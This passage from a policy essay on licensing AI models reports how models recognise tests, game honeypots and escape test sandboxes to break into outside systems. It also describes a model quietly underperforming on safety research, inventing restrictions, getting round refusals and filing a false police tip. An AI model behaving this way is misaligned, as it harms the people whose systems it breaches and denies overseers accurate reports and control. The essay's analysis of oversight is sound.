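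The calculation assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent, which is generous. If they consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the scenario, the examiners have closer to 100 independent observations, and the model could misbehave in up to 3 percent of scenarios. OpenAI's honeypot test used only two planted systems, and the company cautions that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

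Worse, the calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model could misbehave in 1 percent of real uses but never when it recognizes a test.

| Share of the 3,000 trials that the model recognizes | Trials that could reveal the problem | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 1,500 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 300 | 5% |
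| 99% | 30 | 74% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

This model would misbehave 100,000 times in 10 million uses, ten times the limit the examiners thought they had established. If it recognized 50 percent of the trials as tests, which is close to Astra's highest rate in Apollo's tests, the examiners would still catch it easily. They would have serious trouble only if the model recognized nearly every trial, and past that point extra trials would be useless. The model might well recognize nearly every trial for the gravest kinds of misbehavior, because a convincing chance to seize control of a data center is harder to fake than a convincing coding task.

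### Training on the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop this. They trained different versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often each misbehaved in three kinds of honeypot, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Without extra training, the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

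The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well in generated scenarios similar to the honeypots, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15 percent. They then had the AI write new responses under instructions that encouraged it to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The new transcripts also included reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With almost three times as much material, it fell to about 1 percent.

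Training on cases like the honeypot tests nearly eliminated misaligned behavior on those tests, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on these scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

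Training worked better with conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is not tempted to misbehave. A model trained on these did as well on the honeypots as one trained on the largest honeypot set, and better on an audit, with about one twenty-eighth as much material. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

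So alignment training can carry over to new situations, but Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why some of their methods worked. They also warn that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

### What a published pass mark would do

Suppose a law granted licenses to models that misbehaved in no more than 5 percent of these honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent, would fail. Its developer could get it to pass by training it on either near copies of the test or ethical advice. The two resulting models would have almost the same score, so an agency that looked only at the score would license both, even though only the one trained on ethical advice would also have done better on the audit.

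Anyone who finds a model misbehaving, including an honest developer, is likely to train it on examples of the right behavior. This was the first thing Kutasov and colleagues tried, with no license at stake. Requiring a pass mark for a license would add a deadline and a large reward for the quickest fix.

Secret tests, like the agency's second set for Heron, would help, but they become less reliable with repeated use. If a badly aligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 20 slightly different versions has about an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The developer also learns something from every rejection. An agency would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and keep writing new tests.

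It could also require tests devised after training ended. OpenAI used two such tests on Astra. In one, an automated reviewer had just refused to allow a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The second result is more informative than another zero would have been, because it shows a fault that training had not removed.

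Competitors could also test each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies did this in 2025, each using its own internal tests. A company can't easily train on a test it hasn't seen, although after a few rounds it would have a good idea of what its rival looks for.

### Poor work that looked like honest effort

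Even secret tests check only for failures that examiners have imagined. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a failure that the company's monitors mostly missed.

OpenAI's researchers began complaining about Astra in August. On safety projects, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One project, on how to test models for sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

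According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI created pairs of programming tasks to test whether the subject of the work affected how a model performed. The code in each pair was identical except for the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. OpenAI graded the work against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two.

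Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed them. When OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to hold back, the gap was 4.7 points. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run in which the reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts were linked to the poor work, but it doesn't prove that they caused it, since the runs without doubts may have involved different tasks.

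Thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's report at length, describes the same behavior in daily use. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of requests for safety work and 0.11 percent of requests for capabilities work. OpenAI thinks the true rates may be higher, because most of the gap in its experiment remained even when the reasoning stated no such decision.

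OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask for things that sound harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor. Telling Astra to be careful also widened the gap by half. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the underlying drive didn't seem malicious. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. That seems right, and whether a model discloses its reluctance matters more for licensing than its motive, because researchers can plan around a refusal but may mistake covert poor work for an honest negative result.

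Outside testers had looked for something close to this before Astra's release. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research in a simulated AI company, and very few refusals. Its test may have been sound for the behavior it was meant to detect, but a model that does less without saying so is easy to mistake for one that finds the work difficult. The score of 10 percent would not have looked odd without the matching score of 16 percent. If the checklist items were independent, a comparison like that would need about 500 in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

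Developers increasingly use AI to write and run evaluations, which is a further problem for an agency that relies on a developer's own tests. In some of the cases OpenAI published, Astra filtered out part of the samples in a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. A fault of this kind could weaken the tests meant to find it. According to Transformer, OpenAI had acknowledged in September that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

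### What could supplement behavioral tests

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity. It could help most with evaluation awareness, because a model that has learned to control its written reasoning may not be able to control all of its internal activity. If researchers could locate the internal signal for "this is a test", they could suppress it and see whether the model behaved worse. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods are still experimental. Probes for hidden goals are also hard to validate, because researchers have few models with known hidden goals to try them on, and they made most of those on purpose. A license could require a developer to report interpretability results, but regulators can't yet rely on them to decide whether to grant one.

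Training records are available now, at least to the developer. An auditor could use them to check whether the training material resembled the tests and whether any reward favored concealment, but would need records of the whole process. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training at the final stage could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. An auditor who inspected only the final stage would have no reason to expect a difference.

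OpenAI's investigation of Astra shows both the value and the limits of such records. OpenAI tested earlier versions of the model and found that the gap between safety and capabilities work grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders used in training tended to score covert underperformance above both an open refusal and a complete answer. OpenAI also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When it subtracted that set's effect from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared. Yet neither the grader nor the examples fully explained the behavior, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI had not established the cause. An outside auditor with the same access would probably do no better, and most get far less. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for only two days,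 and it could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on evaluation awareness because it had no access to the older model's reasoning.

Evidence from use avoids the artificiality of tests, and developers can get some of it before release. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools. A judge asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

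A monitor then looked for serious misbehavior, defined as acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. At the rate the monitor found, Astra would seriously misbehave about 6,300 times in 10 million similar tasks. This figure is more useful to an agency than a count of zero from a honeypot test, because it comes from a broad sample of real work.

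Evidence from actual use has limits too. OpenAI's employees may use a model differently from its customers, and a rare opportunity for catastrophe might not occur even once in 54,000 ordinary tasks. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought, which is becoming less trustworthy. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Evidence from use also arrives after people have started to rely on the model, so it is better suited to renewing or widening a license than to granting one.

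### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of alignment evaluations can reply that a test doesn't have to catch everything to be worth running. Many failures are crude enough to detect without sophisticated methods. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model doing a browsing task found a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. Tests have also stopped a release. OpenAI canceled the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal testing had found more deception than in its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

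Developers also need tests to measure whether a remedy works. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo Research trained models not to covertly withhold or distort information, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Some of that drop may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests, and a few serious cases remained.

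A simple calculation shows how much a test can reduce risk and how easily that benefit can be lost. Suppose one frontier model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a test catches 60 percent of the faulty models while wrongly failing 5 percent of the sound ones. A model that passes has about a 4.5 percent chance of being faulty, less than half the original risk. If developers train to the test until it catches only 10 percent of faulty models, that chance rises to 9.5 percent and the test is almost useless. The main change the agency would notice is that more applicants were passing.

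Publication creates a record that others can check. Six days after releasing Astra's safety report, OpenAI revised the section on alignment to stress that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable. Because AISI's finding of no sabotage was public, anyone could compare it with OpenAI's finding two months later. Over time, such comparisons might show which tests to trust.

As with misuse, tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a model attacks a honeypot in half its attempts, an agency has good grounds to restrict it, even if the model suspected a test. Seeing no attacks tells the agency only that the model lacks one obvious fault. This limitation is a main reason for someone who fears a single catastrophic failure to prefer a halt.

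### What would justify relying on a pass

Blind trials would be the most direct check on the examiners. One team would train some models to have hidden goals and leave others unchanged, and the examiners would have to identify the altered models without knowing how many there were. If they caught 29 faulty models in a row, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 90 percent of models with similar faults. They would also have to clear nearly all the sound models, or the agency would block too many of them. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally, so success in these trials would be necessary but not enough.

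Developers could test the evaluations against real-world use by publishing, before each release, the rate of serious misbehavior they expect. An independent body would later publish the actual rate. OpenAI's simulation already produces something like a forecast, and the company says it now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools. If such forecasts proved accurate for a dozen or more models from several companies, an agency could reasonably use them to set conditions for ordinary tasks. They would still be of little use for estimating the risk of disasters too rare to appear in the data.

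Researchers would also need to show that the results don't depend on the model knowing it is being tested. The rate at which the model recognizes tests would have to fall close to the rate at which it mistakes real work for a test, with evidence from the model's internals that it hadn't just stopped mentioning its suspicions. Results would have to improve on both the official tests and audits the developer had never seen.

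OpenAI could make an unusually good trial of alignment audits possible, because it kept, or could recreate, versions of Astra from different stages of training. Over those stages, covert underperformance grew from almost nothing to a six-point gap. Examiners who did not know which version was which could run a general alignment audit, one not designed around this fault, and try to put the versions in order. If they could not, a clean result from the same audit would be weak grounds for licensing a new model.

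## Internal use, open-weight models and foreign developers

Even an excellent audit can protect people only if the developer must pass it before the harm occurs. A license that applies at release comes too late for a model that misbehaves inside the company, and it can do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. Both became practical problems in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the computers behind a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal evaluation. When the site refused it some information, the agent found a way around the refusal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server. It saw unpublished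 aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, until OpenAI discovered it on August 11 while looking for misaligned behavior by its models. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days later, on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox. It said it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts".

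This was misalignment, not misuse, because nobody had asked the agent to break in. A release license would have changed little. If the model was still unreleased, OpenAI would not yet have needed to apply for one. If it was already on sale, OpenAI would have had its license, and the conditions would mostly have been about customers. The agency could have demanded a remedy before the next release, but only after OpenAI had found the breach and reported it.

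Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested instead that governments first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). An Australian task force is investigating whether anyone committed a crime. But such laws usually depend on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the Medicare breach.

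### Escapes during safety tests

Some of the more serious incidents that summer happened during the kind of tests for dangerous abilities that a license would require. On July 9, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking exercises when its models used an unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

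Anthropic began reviewing its tests on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic (2026) eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems, the earliest in January. In each case the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

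Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so an agency that relied on the same audits would presumably have licensed Mythos 5.

The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on released models, as is usual in capability tests. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. The safeguards that a release license requires would therefore have worked, but the license would not have required them during testing.

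A law that required more capability tests would create more chances for such accidents, unless it also regulated the tests. An agency could ask for proof that a test network is cut off from the internet, and for a monitor that stays on when the other safeguards are off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that works roughly like such a monitor. It blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

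### A false tip and other small trespasses

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. After getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used the flaw to run its own commands and finish the calculation. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form. During a researcher's own work rather than a test, Mythos 5 used an access token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.

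In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, saying it had seen "someone matching the description in the area", though the page described no suspect. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

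Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so it would already have had permission under a release license. A duty to monitor internal use might have shortened the 72 days. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of the disclosure, American officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. This requirement probably helps the victims more than a release license would, but only once the company itself knows what happened.

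### Which rules cover internal use?

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more fully than a release license would. In addition to its emergency orders, which also cover internal use, the Act would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. A verifier would have to assess the risks of both internal use and release.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill might not have covered the Medicare breach. It requires developers to report "loss of control" of a frontier model, but doesn't specify whether an agent that ignores a website's refusal is out of control. If it is, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning the facts, or by around August 14. The report would have gone to an official in Washington, and the bill doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. The deadline also would not have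 shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law applies. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official partly disagrees. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

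The official's reading would make a developer's duties depend on luck. Two companies could run the same careless test, and only the one whose model escaped would come under the Act. Like liability, this would take effect after the harm, so neither company would have a clear duty beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory would apply to both companies, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, so there may be an answer in 2027. In its first formal demands for information, on August 29, the Commission asked about monitoring models once they are on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory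 Powers* (2026).

Licensing internal use one model at a time would be impractical, because a developer saves and tries out many versions during a single training run. An agency could instead give the developer a standing permit with conditions on test networks, logs and monitoring. It could also require separate approval before a new model works unattended with access to the internet or the developer's own code. That approval would come close to the point where the incidents of 2026 began.

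### Why published weights defeat safeguards

A check at release is better suited to misuse, but only while the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and nobody monitors their requests. In the earlier example of an attacker who makes up to 100 attempts, banning accounts worked only because the company could see each attempt. A downloaded model has no account to ban, and revoking the license would stop only further distribution by the developer.

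A regulator's one good opportunity to act is therefore before the weights are published. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial change to a model, so the developer would have to publish a new assessment of catastrophic risk but could then release them. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting in concert with them, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The EU's rules are firmer in one respect. A developer whose model poses systemic risk can't avoid its duties by publishing the weights, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

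The largest open-weight models still need expensive equipment. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who want to use it have to rent those chips, so a government could require the companies that rent them out to check their customers. This protection also weakens over time. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in a year or less.

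### How far behind are open-weight models?

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a fixed index and finding when a closed model first reached it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports his results. Epoch AI (2026) uses its own index of general ability and a separate one for cybersecurity. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks.

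| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General index, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
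| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British test found K3's cyber abilities far behind the frontier.

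For licensing, the figure of six to seven months matters more than the overall three or four, because cyberattacks are among the misuses that worry legislators most. It also agrees with Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). All these estimates count from the public release of closed models. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best that exist.

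### What six months is worth to a hospital

Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software on the day of its release, and its safeguards prevent criminals from using it to find the flaw too. The supplier takes 90 days to write a fix and the hospital takes another 60 to install it, so the hospital is protected after 150 days. If an open-weight model with the same skill arrives after six and a half months, or about 200 days, the fix will have been in place for about 50 days. If it arrives after 93 days, criminals have 57 days to attack before the fix is installed.

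Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the hospital's supplier published its fix in the same way, the hospital could be at risk for the whole 60 days before installation, no matter how far the attacker's model was behind the frontier.

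A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can do doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, a model six and a half months ahead can do tasks 1.8 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, that model can do tasks 2.6 times as long. Defenders with early access to the best model therefore get a larger advantage than the same lag would have given them a year ago, but they also have to prepare for a larger jump when the open-weight model arrives.

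GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, beat AISI's hardest simulated network. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one with the same ability would appear in March or April 2027. That is enough time for a large bank to use Astra to look for its own weaknesses, but probably not enough for a small hospital that hasn't started. A few months might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders against biological weapons, but not to stockpile protective equipment and vaccines.

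### Compute thresholds that models slip under

Most proposals base the license requirement on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and the amount needed falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. The amount will drop below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 in less than eight months and reach about 7 × 10^25 after a year. The rate is uncertain, so the table also shows two others.

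| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Needed after one year | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 × 10^26 | 12 months | 4.3 years |
| Threefold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 7.6 months | 2.7 years |
| Tenfold | 2 × 10^25 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

The last column matters for the EU, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Its lower threshold gains about two years at the middle rate, but it covers many more models at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. Moonshot says Kimi K3's design gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing. If that means a given ability needs 2.5 times less computing, a single new design would cut the computing needed for the model in this example from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25.

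The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether better algorithms and hardware warrant an increase. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because large models stop being unusual as more companies become able to train them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do. Read literally, the Act would not let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

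A spending threshold, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, would keep a company like Anthropic covered however efficiently it trained its models, but it would miss a small company that copied the same methods cheaply. An agency could cover both by also requiring a license for any model able to beat a hard cyber range, whatever it had cost. Someone would then have to test models whose developers had no obligations to the agency. This is fairly easy for open-weight models because the agency can download them, but by then they are already available to everyone.

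### Developers in other countries

An American license can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about a month after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models (Chen, 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick said models like K3 could make the government question whether to slow American companies with reviews before release. If a review takes three months and the best Chinese model is three months behind, the public gets the unreviewed Chinese model at about the same time as the reviewed American one. The license would then delay access for honest customers without keeping the ability from criminals.

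That assumes Chinese developers would keep the same pace whatever American companies released, which they probably wouldn't. Thezvi thinks Moonshot partly distilled K3 from Claude, meaning it trained K3 on Claude's answers, though he says this explains only part of K3's success. A rival can't train on the answers of a model it can't use, so delaying a closed model would also delay some of the models that copy it. Thezvi also objects to the broader argument that China's progress justifies dropping precautions or selling China the chips to go further.

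Foreign competition is a weaker objection to licensing when the danger is misalignment. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, an American company, which was running a test that Australia could not have inspected beforehand. Only the US government was well placed to inspect it. A US license that covered internal use would have protected Australians as well as Americans, whatever China did. It would do nothing about a misaligned model in a Chinese laboratory, which might be just as dangerous to both.

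Governments have some influence over foreign companies that want customers in their countries. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in American foreign commerce, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received information requests from the European Commission in August. A fine or a ban on sales matters much more to a company with paying users in Europe than to one that only posts its model weights online.

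### Stolen weights and controlled chips

A thief who copies a closed model's weights reduces the lag to zero. Licenses can help by requiring better security, and some precautions are simple, such as limiting how fast the machines that store the weights can send data out. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second but about two weeks at 10 megabits per second, which gives guards far more time to notice. The same limit would slow a misaligned model that was trying to copy itself out.

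If five licensed companies each have a 5 percent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one loses a model is about 23 percent. If the thief then publishes the weights, the security of the other four no longer matters much for misuse. An agency that inspected only the market leader would miss most of this risk.

Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy them over a network. Export controls can slow the training of foreign models, and rules for cloud providers could reach people who run downloaded models. The suggested setup for Kimi K3 has at least four times as many chips as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside a monitored facility. But a government acting alone can watch only the data centers in its own territory, and a criminal could rent chips elsewhere. Hardware controls would therefore work much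 better if the main chip-making and data-center countries applied the same rules. Without cooperation, the controls provide extra time, as the lag in open-weight models does, but become less useful as smaller models catch up.

### How much coverage is enough?

The public record is not yet enough to tell where most of the harm arises. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 came largely from tests, partly because that is where the companies searched. After its first search missed a breach, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training. Nobody can search what people do with downloaded models. An independent body could record whether each serious incident happened in a test, in a company's own work, through a customer's account or on a downloaded copy. If 15 of the first 20 serious cases of misalignment arose before release, that would be good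 evidence that a release license misses most of them, provided that companies reported later incidents just as thoroughly.

For misuse, the most useful comparison is between the lag and the time defenders need. AISI could measure the lag directly, on a task that resembles an attack, by running every major open-weight model on its cyber ranges as soon as the weights appeared. Hospitals and power companies could report how long they took to install urgent fixes. If nine in ten finished before the open-weight models arrived, a six-month delay would be valuable. If half did not, a license on closed models would need much more help from other defenses. The cyber range tests would also show that a compute threshold was too high if even one model below it beat the hardest range.

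It would also help to know how much open-weight developers depend on closed models. The safeguards on the public Claude models block many cyber tasks, so rivals can't easily train on Claude's answers to them. If training on closed models' answers matters a great deal, open-weight models should be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI estimates that their lag is two or three months longer in cybersecurity, though other factors could explain this, such as a lack of good training material. Anthropic relaxed its safeguards when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. If the cyber lag shrank soon after a change like that, it would be better evidence that restricting closed models also slows open ones.

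## The power that licensing gives to governments and license holders

A license that covered tests, internal use and published weights would apply at most of the points where harm from AI begins. It would also give officials great power over a handful of companies, and leave those companies in control of systems that nobody else is allowed to build. Some of this happened in the United States in 2026, when the government began deciding which models the public could use, although Congress had never passed a licensing law.

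### From a voluntary order to an export ban

On June 2, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

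The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Agencies keep all their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable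 5* (2026).

The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

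On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. He wrote that the company would no longer need "a license" to do so, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The department kept the right to bring back the license requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5,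 as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI released the model to around 20 partners on June 26, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials cleared a broad launch 12 days later.

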